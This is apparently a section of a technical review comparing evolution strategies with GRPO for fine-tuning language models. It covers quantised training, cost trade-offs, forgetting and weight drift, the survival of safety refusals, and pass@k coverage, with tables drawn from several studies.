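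Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, so the speed figure excludes the time spent on that fine-tuning. It also excludes hyperparameter tuning. The researchers tried nine learning rates for the gradient-based LoRA baselines but used one fixed initial step size for CMA-ES throughout. If the gradient method needs such a search on each new task, its total time is longer than that of its best run.

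### Training quantised weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually eight or four instead of sixteen. A model with 72 billion weights takes 144 gigabytes at sixteen bits and 36 at four, so the four-bit weights fit on a single 80-gigabyte card. Gradient training is difficult with so few bits and generally keeps some values at higher precision. ES only needs to run the model, so in principle it can train the model in the same quantised format that people will use.

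Rounding is a bigger problem with quantised weights than with bf16 weights. If the largest weight in a group is 0.1 and an 8-bit format divides the range from 0 to 0.1 into 127 steps, neighbouring values are about 0.0008 apart, eight times the size of a typical ES update with the Countdown settings. Plain ES would therefore not work well on quantised weights.

ESSA avoids the problem by keeping the quantised weights fixed and changing only the few thousand parameters it adds. This let Korotyshova and colleagues evaluate each candidate for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Using 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

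Researchers have also used EGGROLL to train quantised weights themselves, but to repair damage from quantisation rather than to teach the model anything new from a reward. They converted a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 8-bit integers, after which it could not solve any of the GSM8K validation problems. They then used EGGROLL to train it to match the original model's token probabilities on written GSM8K solutions, and it gradually became able to solve some of the problems again. They combined EGGROLL with Adam, which uses up part of the memory that ES normally saves.

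*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports using ES to pretrain a small language model with only integers. With a population of about a million, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. But ES used around 180 times as many GPU-hours. ES can train a model that backpropagation cannot easily handle, but the extra computation makes sense only if data are scarce and computing time is plentiful.

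### When each method is cheaper

If there is enough memory for backpropagation and the processors have fast connections, GRPO will usually be more efficient whenever ES needs more than about four times as many answers. These conditions hold in most well-equipped laboratories. They also held in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, where GRPO came close to the accuracy of ES with a fraction of the arithmetic.

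ES becomes attractive when a GPU has enough memory to generate text with a model but not to train all of its parameters. A run that takes twice as long on one GPU can still cost less than a run on three or four, and someone with only one GPU can't do the larger run. LoRA-GRPO is the closest competitor here, so directly comparing its memory use and running time with those of full-parameter ES would be more useful than another comparison between ES and full-parameter GRPO.

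ES also gains when many processors are linked by slow connections, or when the model's design leaves room for very large batches. Long answers favor ES by increasing the activations that GRPO has to store or recompute, but they also make generation, where ES does more work, a larger share of the total time.

Slow scoring reduces the advantage of ES. Checking an arithmetic answer takes almost no time, but running a large reward model or a long set of program tests can take as long as generating the answer. If scoring takes time s per answer, the number of answers ES can generate and score in a given time falls from 1 + t/g to 1 + t/(g + s) times GRPO's. With t = 2g, ES can process three times as many answers as GRPO when scoring time is negligible, but only twice as many when scoring takes as long as generation. Korotyshova and colleagues accordingly recommend ESSA for settings where rewards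 take little compute to evaluate.

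## What training on one task does to the model's other abilities

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. They disagree about whether ES causes more forgetting than GRPO. If it does, its memory savings are less attractive. The question matters most for continual learning, where people keep training a deployed model on new tasks and expect it to retain the old ones.

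### How much the models forgot

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested its checkpoints on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. With ES, Countdown accuracy was near its maximum after about 200 iterations. Later updates brought almost no gain on Countdown but kept lowering HellaSwag accuracy, which ended about 10% below its best value in the run. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable throughout.

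This finding comes from one model, one training task and one held-out test. The GRPO runs also had a small KL penalty, which discourages drift, and the ES runs had none.

Hoy and colleagues removed that difference by switching the penalty off. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, MATH, chemistry and BoolQ, one after another, with 100 ES iterations per task. After each task they tested the model on MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and IFEval (541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword).

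Held-out accuracy, in %:

| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Countdown, MATH | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Countdown, MATH, chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| All four tasks | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

MMLU accuracy fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The random choice of questions shifts an MMLU score by about 0.4 points and a score on IFEval, a much smaller test, by about 1.7. ES's MMLU loss is well outside these ranges, but the IFEval changes are not. The largest MMLU drop came during chemistry training. MMLU and the chemistry task ask for answers in the same format, so a change in how the model writes its answers probably does not explain that drop.

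The model can also forget the tasks it has just learned. Under ES, Countdown accuracy averaged 74.5% after Countdown training and 64.9% at the end of the sequence, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points over three seeds. Under GRPO, it went from 69.2% to 70.5%. The difference was much larger on Llama-3.2-3B, which Hoy and colleagues trained with one seed. ES raised Countdown accuracy from 2.4% to 37.4%, but training on the next three tasks lowered it to 20.3%, erasing about half of the gain. MATH accuracy under ES ended where it had started, at 38.2%. GRPO kept its Countdown gain and finished at 46.4% on MATH.

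Hoy and colleagues limited all these ES runs to 100 iterations per task because Qwen3-4B lost clearly more performance on earlier tasks with 300. Even 100 iterations did not preserve Llama's performance on Countdown.

Training on one task can also improve a model's performance on others. ES training on Countdown and MATH raised Qwen3-4B's chemistry accuracy from 63.8% to 69.5% before any chemistry training. GRPO showed little transfer of this kind.

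### Changes in the model's outputs

Accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong answer becomes right. To detect smaller changes, Hoy and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model after each training stage and the model before it, on all four tasks. They totaled the divergence over the four stages, then divided the average for the three other tasks by the figure for the trained task. A ratio of 0 means that training changed the outputs only on the trained task, while a ratio of 1 means that it changed them just as much, on average, on the other tasks.

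The ratio averaged 0.533 for ES and 0.228 for GRPO over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.407 and 0.108. The ES average is 2.3 times as large, but the difference is only about 1.25 times its standard error, so the ratio alone is weak evidence.

The separate measurements are more convincing. Median KL divergence was larger with ES than with GRPO in all twelve off-task comparisons (four training stages, each measured on the three other tasks). After MATH training, for example, the median on chemistry was 0.313 with ES and 0.010 with GRPO.

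However, GRPO sometimes changed the model's behavior considerably on tasks it wasn't trained on. In one of the three seeds, chemistry training produced a KL divergence of 4.4 on BoolQ, compared with a median of 0.04. With so few runs, one such outlier can strongly affect the average.

### Why ES moves the weights so far

Much of the drift follows from the ES update itself. Even a weight with no effect on the reward typically moves by α/√N per update, because its noise and the z-scores correlate by chance. The variance of this step is α²/N. Separate updates are independent, so their variances add, giving α²T/N after T updates. If none of the d weights affected the reward, the expected squared distance from the starting model would be

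E‖Δθ‖² = α²Td/N.

As in a random walk, the distance keeps growing in proportion to the square root of the number of updates.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with 4.02 billion weights. For 100 updates, the formula gives a squared distance of about 7,540, or a distance of about 87.

| After training on | ES updates | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
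|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Countdown, MATH | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Countdown, MATH, chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| All four tasks | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The agreement is close even though the formula has no fitted constants and assumes the model learns nothing. In longer runs of 500 updates, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction for both Qwen and Llama. GRPO's distance levelled off after about 50 steps.

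The model learns, but learning accounts for very little of the movement in its weights. Hoy and colleagues split the displacement into signal, the movement guided by the reward, and diffusion, the random walk. In their linear model of the reward, the average update moves the weights along the gradient by at most α, so 100 updates contribute at most 0.075 of signal, compared with 87 of diffusion.

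As in Liang and colleagues' hill-shaped model, curvature limits the random walk in some directions. In a completely flat direction, nothing pulls the weights back, so the random walk continues for as long as training does, whereas gradient descent doesn't move the weights in that direction.

The few weights that didn't follow the random-walk law are consistent with this explanation. They belong to the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In Llama, they moved mostly before about update 130 of 500, as expected if the reward limited how far they could move. These layers contain a tiny share of the weights, so they barely affect the total distance.

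With σ = 0.0015, a single perturbation moves the model a distance of about 95. After 100 updates, the trained model is 87 from the starting model, nearly as far as a single perturbation would move it. After 400 updates, it is 1.8 times as far from the starting model as a single perturbation would move it.

### Different directions with no drop between them

The ES and GRPO displacements are almost at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.0001 after training on Countdown and 0.00027 after all four tasks, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the overlap is larger than expected by chance.

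Diffusion explains most, but not all, of the near-zero cosine between the ES and GRPO displacements, because a long random walk in a high-dimensional space ends up almost orthogonal to any given direction. If the ES displacement were the whole GRPO displacement plus random noise, the cosine after Countdown would be about 1.00/87.28, or 0.011, which is a hundred times the measured value. So either most of GRPO's movement is also irrelevant to the task, or ES improves the model through different directions. These measurements are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

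Despite the angle, Hoy and colleagues could move from one solution to the other without losing accuracy. They mixed the two sets of weights,

θ(m) = (1 − m) · θ_ES + m · θ_GRPO,

and tested the mixtures with m at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On all four training tasks, accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two endpoints. The likely reason is that moving from ES to GRPO mostly undoes the diffusion, and the reward hardly changes in those directions.

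Testing only three mixtures could miss a narrow dip in accuracy, and Dailey and colleagues saw accuracy change abruptly over very short distances in weight space. The test also covers only the tasks the models trained on. Measuring MMLU at the same points would show whether a half-and-half mixture recovers general knowledge while keeping the new skills.

### Whether distance causes forgetting

Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to large, dense weight changes. After 500 iterations, their ES model had moved about a thousand times as far from the starting model as their GRPO model had. But the two methods also differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't establish that the weight changes caused the forgetting.

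Hoy and colleagues came closer to a causal test by shifting models' weights increasing distances along the ES direction, the GRPO direction and random directions, then measuring held-out accuracy. Moving along the ES direction did about as much damage as moving in a random direction. Random directions contain nothing learned from the task, so distance alone can harm the model. Moving along the GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance than either, so a thousandfold difference in distance does not imply a thousandfold difference in damage.

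Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that changes in output probabilities predict forgetting much better than changes in weights. They found that, at similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO without a KL penalty preserved prior abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers.

To find out why, they used a network small enough to train many times. They pretrained it to classify images of clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, any answer with the right parity counted as correct, so many different sets of output probabilities could score perfectly. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change each accounted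 for 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that policy-gradient methods forget less than supervised fine-tuning because they reweight answers the model already gives. Among the many ways to solve a task, these methods tend towards one that stays close to the starting model's output probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have written. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose fine-tuning targets as close as possible to the starting model's own outputs, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than policy gradients did.

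None of their experiments used ES, and KL divergence on the new task may not work as well for ES, because diffusion can change a model's behaviour on other tasks without affecting the trained task much. This happened in the first stage of Hoy and colleagues' sequence, where the median KL divergence on Countdown was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, yet ES changed the outputs more on all three other tasks. MMLU accuracy was 77.0% for both methods at that point, so the smaller divergence on Countdown did not come with better retention of general knowledge.

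The later stages give some evidence that MMLU losses depend more on how much the outputs change than on distance. ES adds about the same squared distance in every stage, but the MMLU losses were 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points. The largest loss came with chemistry, which also had the largest median change in outputs on the trained task. A single sequence of four tasks is too little to settle the question, especially since the change in outputs for chemistry varied from 0.1 to 3.1 between seeds.

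Ba and colleagues provide the main evidence that ES can move a model far from its starting point without causing much forgetting. Their ES models ended 41 to 44 times as far from the starting model as their GRPO models. After they trained three models on GSM8K, average single-answer accuracy on five other tests changed as follows.

Change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | ES | GRPO |
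|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 |

There is no sign of broad forgetting here, although GRPO did better on every model. Ba and colleagues conclude that ES preserves held-out performance better than GRPO, but this depends on giving the model many attempts at each question. Average scores can also hide losses, because a model that forgets 5% of the answers and learns another 5% scores the same as before.

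Ba and colleagues suggest that overfitting to a small training set caused the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' experiment. This is possible, but overfitting to 200 puzzles would normally also lower accuracy on new puzzles, and Countdown validation accuracy levelled off rather than falling. The two groups' experiments also differ in task, training data and held-out tests, so comparing them cannot identify the cause of the forgetting.

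Another difference, the size of the weight changes, may matter more. The weights of Ba and colleagues' models changed a lot by the standards of GRPO, but not by the standards of ES. Their reported distribution of weight changes for the three models implies a typical change of about 0.0008 per weight. The random-walk law gives 0.0014 for Hoy and colleagues' model after one task and 0.0027 after four. It gives 0.0020 for 500 iterations with Qiu and colleagues' Countdown settings, which Abdi and colleagues probably used.

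The runs that moved the model's weights least showed no broad forgetting. Hoy and colleagues' model lost half a point on MMLU after training on one task, and the heavier losses came in the two longer runs. Hoy and colleagues describe the starting model as sitting on a broad plateau, where its weights can move some distance before its general abilities suffer. That would reconcile most of the results, but the models and tests differ too much to tell how far the weights can move before this happens.

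### Sparse updates and number formats

GRPO appears to change far fewer weights than ES. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, about 88% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES. Abdi and colleagues found a similar contrast with a stricter threshold and suggest that GRPO makes targeted edits that interfere less with existing abilities.

Another possible explanation is rounding. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity in their own policy-gradient runs came from the bf16 number format. When they trained in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

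A rough calculation shows how many weight changes rounding can discard. Hoy and colleagues ran GRPO with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a version of the Adam optimiser, which typically changes each weight by about the learning rate. For a weight of 0.02, the gap between bf16 values is about ten times that change, so the weight rounds back to its old value. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 can change. If the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 85% of them are too large to change, which is close to the measured 88%. The calculation will not fit every run, because some training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights, which lets small changes accumulate.

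Ba and colleagues' results also show signs of rounding. The largest change GRPO made to a weight in their Llama model was 0.00024414, or 2⁻¹², which is exactly one bf16 step for a weight between about 0.03 and 0.06.

Rounding may therefore explain most of GRPO's sparsity, but it cannot explain the difference in distance. Even if every weight in Qwen3-4B had changed by 0.00005, GRPO's distance would have been about 3, far below ES's distance of 87.

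In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, ES also spread its changes to each weight matrix more evenly across directions than GRPO did. They measured this with stable rank, which is the sum of a change's squared strengths in all directions divided by its squared strength in the strongest direction. For example, a change with a strength of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others has an ordinary rank of 100 but a stable rank of about 2. The average stable rank was 60 to 103 for GRPO's changes and about 1,100 for those of ES. Shenfeld and colleagues report that all the methods they tested made full-rank changes, which is compatible with these results because ordinary rank counts even the weakest direction.

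### Ways to limit the drift

Under the random-walk law, progress along the gradient grows with αT, while the squared diffusion is α²T/N. For a fixed amount of progress, the squared diffusion is therefore inversely proportional to N × T, the total number of perturbed models, regardless of how the run divides them among its updates. Cho and Han's result has the same property. Larger populations can reduce the drift, but they cannot make it as small as GRPO's, since reducing the distance from 87 to GRPO's 1.00 in this way would take about 7,600 times as many perturbed models.

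Early stopping requires no extra training and fits the evidence best. In Abdi and colleagues' run, stopping at about 200 iterations would have kept nearly all the Countdown gain and avoided the later decline on HellaSwag. Stopping early sacrifices more of the gain on other tasks. In Hoy and colleagues' single-task runs, chemistry accuracy was still 8 points lower at 100 iterations than at 300. Early stopping also requires held-out tests during training, because the reward doesn't show whether other abilities are declining.

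Weight decay towards the starting model would stop the walk from growing indefinitely. After each update, the program would shrink every weight's displacement by a small fraction λ. The variance of each weight would then settle at

α² / (N · (1 − (1 − λ)²)).

With λ = 0.01, this equals the variance of about 50 updates without decay. In Hoy and colleagues' setting, the distance would level off near 62. The decay also shrinks what the model has learned, which limits the signal to about 100 updates' worth of progress. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes a selective version for gradient training. It applies the decay only where the gradient indicates that an update is heading towards higher loss, but ES has no such gradient.

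LoRA and ESSA both reduce d directly by searching fewer parameters, but a restricted search may also learn less. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* cites evidence from gradient training that LoRA reduces forgetting only to the extent that it also learns less.

Choosing the update directions carefully may work better than using fewer of them. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) confines each update to the directions in which a weight matrix has the least effect on its inputs. Protecting as much as 99% of the space greatly reduced forgetting, and the models still learned the new task well. The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs. The method does not depend on a particular optimiser, so ES could in principle draw its noise from the same directions.

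After training Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ba and colleagues reset every weight that had moved by 0.0015 or less. This undid 92% of the changes and reduced the distance from the original weights by 36%, while accuracy on the training task stayed broadly the same. They infer that a small set of larger changes produces the gains. The sizes alone are not evidence that this set is special, since a random walk would produce a similar distribution. A normal distribution matched to their data at 0.001 puts 94% of the changes below 0.0015. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen changes would be a useful control. Their models had forgotten little, so it is also unclear whether this pruning can restore a lost ability.

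The Cognizant AI Lab, where several of the Qiu et al. researchers work, disputes that the losses are permanent. *Preventing forgetting in LLM training with evolution strategies* reports that accuracy on prior tasks often recovers later in the same ES run, and that similar drift can occur with reinforcement learning. Recovery would be evidence against the simplest version of the idea that losses grow with distance from the starting weights, because a random walk in billions of dimensions keeps moving away from its start.

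*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes a temporary drop plausible. It pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that omitted some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but the information about them inside the network deteriorated only after much longer training. This was supervised fine-tuning, and the diffuse noise of ES might affect stored information differently. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) announced that the lab had fixed the problem in ES. A replication by another group, with several held-out tests and seeds, would make that claim much stronger.

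### Whether safety behaviour survives

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can undo this. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning for another purpose substantially weakened a model's safeguards. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES may preserve ethical guardrails better than reinforcement learning does. In their experiment on short answers, ES changed the model's output probabilities less than GRPO did, which gives some reason for optimism.

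No published study appears to have tested the suggestion by measuring refusals before and after ES training. The existing held-out tests are poor substitutes. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, and a model that has lost its safeguards could still follow instructions, including harmful ones.

The evidence on drift also raises concern about whether a model will keep refusing harmful requests. When the training prompts contain no such requests, refusing them earns no reward, so nothing in the ES update protects that behaviour from random drift. GRPO does not reward refusals in that case either, but it usually changes outputs on other tasks less. However, refusal might withstand small random changes spread over all the weights better than a concentrated change in the wrong direction. Hoy and colleagues found this pattern for general abilities, where moving the weights in the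 GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance than moving them in the ES direction.

A direct test would take little compute compared with the training runs. It would compare ES and GRPO models that had the same starting point and similar accuracy on the new task, using both harmful requests and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The harmless ones are necessary because a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear perfectly safe. The test would also need several seeds per method, because the off-task changes varied so much in Hoy and colleagues' runs.

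## One good answer or many: what repeated sampling shows

Training can raise a model's accuracy on single answers while making some problems impossible for it to solve. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. After training, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average accuracy on a benchmark of these two problems rises from 35% to 45%. But someone who sampled many answers and checked them could probably have solved both problems before training, and can now solve only the easy one.

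Researchers look for such losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At k = 16, the model almost always solves the easy problem, both before and after training. On the hard problem, training lowers pass@16 from 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, to zero. The average over the two problems falls from 91% to 50%, even though single-answer accuracy rose. Researchers often call pass@k at large k "coverage".

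Evaluators don't know p in practice, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all k-answer subsets that include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 32, pass@16 is 1 − (16 × 15)/(32 × 31), or 76%.

### Why GRPO may narrow the range of answers

A policy gradient favours answers that are already common. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a correct one with a probability of 60%, a wrong one with 30%, and a second correct one, reached by another method, with 10%. The average reward is 0.7, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.3 and the wrong one has −0.7, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The model samples the common correct answer six times as often as the rare one, so the update reinforces it six times as strongly. If each answer had its own adjustable score, one gradient step of size 1 would change the probabilities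 to about 67%, 23% and 9.7%, making the rare answer slightly less likely even though it is correct. Small groups make this worse, because a group of eight misses an answer with a 10% probability 43% of the time. Researchers track this concentration with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and call a severe drop "entropy collapse".

There is substantial evidence that this happens, but not always. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that policy-gradient models beat their starting models when given a few attempts per problem but fell behind when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128 attempts. However, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, cite work in which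 GRPO raised the entropy of two reasoning models. In their own three GRPO runs, entropy fell every time, yet pass@16 on hard MATH problems was not significantly different from the starting model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher model first helps with problems near the limit of the starting model's ability.

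### ES leads when there are many attempts

Two papers from August 2026 report that ES avoids this narrowing. *Beyond the Best Guess*, from the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas, compares ES with GRPO on six Qwen models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K. It also compares three models trained with ES on MATH with released policy-gradient models: Oat-Zero at 7 billion parameters, and SimpleRL-Zoo at 14 and 32 billion. This second comparison used MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva as tests, with k up to 128.

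The policy-gradient models were generally better with only one attempt. On GSM8K, the curves typically crossed at k = 2 attempts, and ES's lead then grew with k. The starting models never overtook ES. At 32 billion parameters, however, ES was clearly ahead of SimpleRL-Zoo only on Minerva, and was competitive with it on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

The paper plots pass@k without listing the values, but its counts of problems gained and lost give an idea of the gaps. A gained problem is one that the starting model failed and the trained model solved. These are the counts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

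| Test | Gained by ES | Lost by ES | Gained by Oat-Zero | Lost by Oat-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

If "solved" means that at least one sampled answer was correct, as the discussion in the paper implies, ES finished 17 problems ahead on MATH500 (3.4 points) and 40 problems ahead out of 272 on Minerva (about 15 points). Some of the gains and losses are luck. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it within 128 attempts, so testing the same model twice would also produce gains and losses. Luck would produce them in similar numbers, but Oat-Zero lost far more problems on Minerva than it gained.

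Ba and colleagues found smaller differences. They sampled 32 answers per problem from the models they trained on GSM8K and DeepScaleR. The first three rows below show averages over six tests, including GSM8K, Countdown and programming, and the last row shows the average over four mathematics tests.

Average score, in %:

| Model | pass@1, start | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, ES | pass@32, start | pass@32, GRPO | pass@32, ES |
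|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO led by 1.2 to 3.0 points with one answer per problem, while ES led by 0.9 to 3.4 points with 32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO scored below the starting model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 combinations of model and test. In the last row, however, GRPO improved coverage too, and ES's lead depends on few problems. Compared with GRPO, ES solved one more problem on AIME 2024, one fewer on AIME 2025, one more on AMC 2023, and seven more on MATH500.

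#### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Some of the gains in the first three rows may come from better guessing. The six tests include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. In 32 attempts at a question, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer 99.99% of the time, a higher rate than any of these models achieved. A model can therefore raise its pass@32 on GPQA by spreading its answers over the four options, whether or not it can solve the question.

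The largest gap on GPQA came from Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 95.5% after ES and 88.4% after GRPO. When Ba and colleagues instead took each model's most common answer out of 32, the ES model scored 30.8%, while the GRPO model and the starting model both scored 33.8%. More varied guesses from the ES model would explain this pattern.

CommonsenseQA has the same problem, with five options per question. Without these two tests, ES still leads GRPO on pass@32 by about 1.1, 2.7 and 1.2 points on the three models, but it leads the starting model by only 0.4 points on each of the Qwen models.

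Guessing is less of a concern when the model has to produce a number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve. They found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the starting model and 23 of 25 with the policy-gradient model.

The link between entropy and coverage is also not entirely clear. When Ba and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, entropy on GPQA fall substantially under GRPO and stayed fairly stable under ES. They report that GRPO's pass@32 on GPQA finished below the starting model's, but their full results show it higher, at 96.0% compared with 94.4%.

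### From varied perturbed models to one updated model

Ba and colleagues also argue mathematically that ES can improve coverage because noise in the weights makes the perturbed models answer differently. Jensen-Shannon diversity measures these differences as the mean KL divergence from each model's output probabilities to the average across models. It is zero if all the models have the same output probabilities, and for small noise it grows with σ².

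Models can also differ only in their wrong answers, which doesn't help anyone find a right one. Ba and colleagues therefore reduce each model's answers to correct or incorrect before measuring diversity. If the models solve a prompt with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the verifier-projected diversity is

h(average p) − average of h(pₙ),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct. If one model solves a prompt 20% of the time and another never does, the diversity is h(0.1) − (h(0.2) + h(0))/2, or about 0.11 bits. If both solve it 10% of the time, the diversity is zero, however different their answers are.

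When the models differ only slightly, this diversity is proportional to the advantage of taking one answer from each model instead of the same number from a single model with their average success rate. The next step gives the better-scoring models more weight. The weighted mixture succeeds more often on a given prompt than an equal mixture if the models with more weight also tend to do better on that prompt.

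But ES combines the noise into one new set of weights instead of keeping the mixture, and averaging weights is different from averaging answers. Ba and colleagues therefore assume that the updated model has almost the same success rate as the mixture on each prompt. They also assume that the mixture outperforms the current model by more than any gap between the mixture and the updated model. Under these assumptions, the updated model has a higher pass@K than the current one.

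The argument depends on a demanding assumption, that the updated model matches the mixture. In the proof, a mismatch in success rates can lower pass@K by up to K times the size of the mismatch. If the mixture's pass@32 is one percentage point higher than the current model's, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the allowed mismatch is below about 0.03 percentage points. Ba and colleagues call the assumption testable but do not report testing it. Because the bound covers the worst case, ES could still improve coverage if the condition fails, but the theorem would no longer explain why.

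In some runs, Dailey and colleagues found every perturbed model worse than the current one. Any mixture of those models also has lower single-answer accuracy than the current model, so the theorem cannot explain why the current model kept improving at K = 1. The theorem might still apply at larger K, since different models may solve different prompts.

ES may preserve variety because the GSM8K runs used greedy decoding, rather than because ES adds noise to the weights. Neither August paper tests this simpler explanation. Under greedy decoding, once the correct answer is the most probable and small changes to the weights don't displace it, ES gains nothing by making it more probable. GRPO samples answers, so it keeps gaining as the same answer's probability rises from 60% to 90%. Ba and colleagues did sample answers during ES training on DeepScaleR, but ES's lead there was too small to settle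 the question. Training the same model with ES at several sampling temperatures would be a better test.

### How fair the comparisons were

Both papers matched the amount of computation in their own runs by giving ES 32 answers per prompt and GRPO eight. The extra answers probably don't explain ES's better coverage. When Yue and colleagues increased GRPO's group from 8 answers to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the GRPO-trained one.

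Training length may matter more. The GSM8K runs in *Beyond the Best Guess* lasted 500 steps with 512 prompts per step, or about 34 passes through the 7,473 training problems. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall steadily during training while pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have kept more coverage. Neither August paper makes the fairest comparison, which would match ES and GRPO checkpoints on single-answer accuracy and then compare pass@k. However, ES often covered more problems than the starting model, so its advantage can't come only from changing the model less.

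The comparisons with released models are less controlled. According to Yue and colleagues, the SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained on both GSM8K and MATH, whereas the corresponding ES models were trained only on MATH. The GRPO model in the last row of Ba and colleagues' results is also a released checkpoint, trained with a KL penalty of 0.001. In a test by Yue and colleagues, a penalty of that size left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128.

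Both papers tested all models at a temperature of 0.6. Lower temperatures favour probable tokens more strongly, so a model with concentrated probabilities may need a higher temperature to show its full coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a policy-gradient model until its entropy matched the starting model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the starting model's. Choosing the best temperature for each model would probably reduce ES's lead without eliminating it.

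#### GRPO variants that aim for coverage

Small changes to the policy-gradient algorithm don't seem to help much. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found only slight differences in pass@1 and pass@256. Methods designed for repeated sampling look more promising. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes PKPO, which uses policy gradients to maximise pass@k directly. Training with a larger k kept entropy higher and helped the model solve more problems at least once. *Beyond the Best Guess* reports that vector policy optimization also improves pass@k but lowers pass@1.

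The August papers do not compare ES with any of these methods. Their results support the claim that ES gives better coverage than ordinary GRPO, but they do not show that policy gradients can't match it. ES could also maximise pass@k directly, which *Beyond the Best Guess* proposes for future work.

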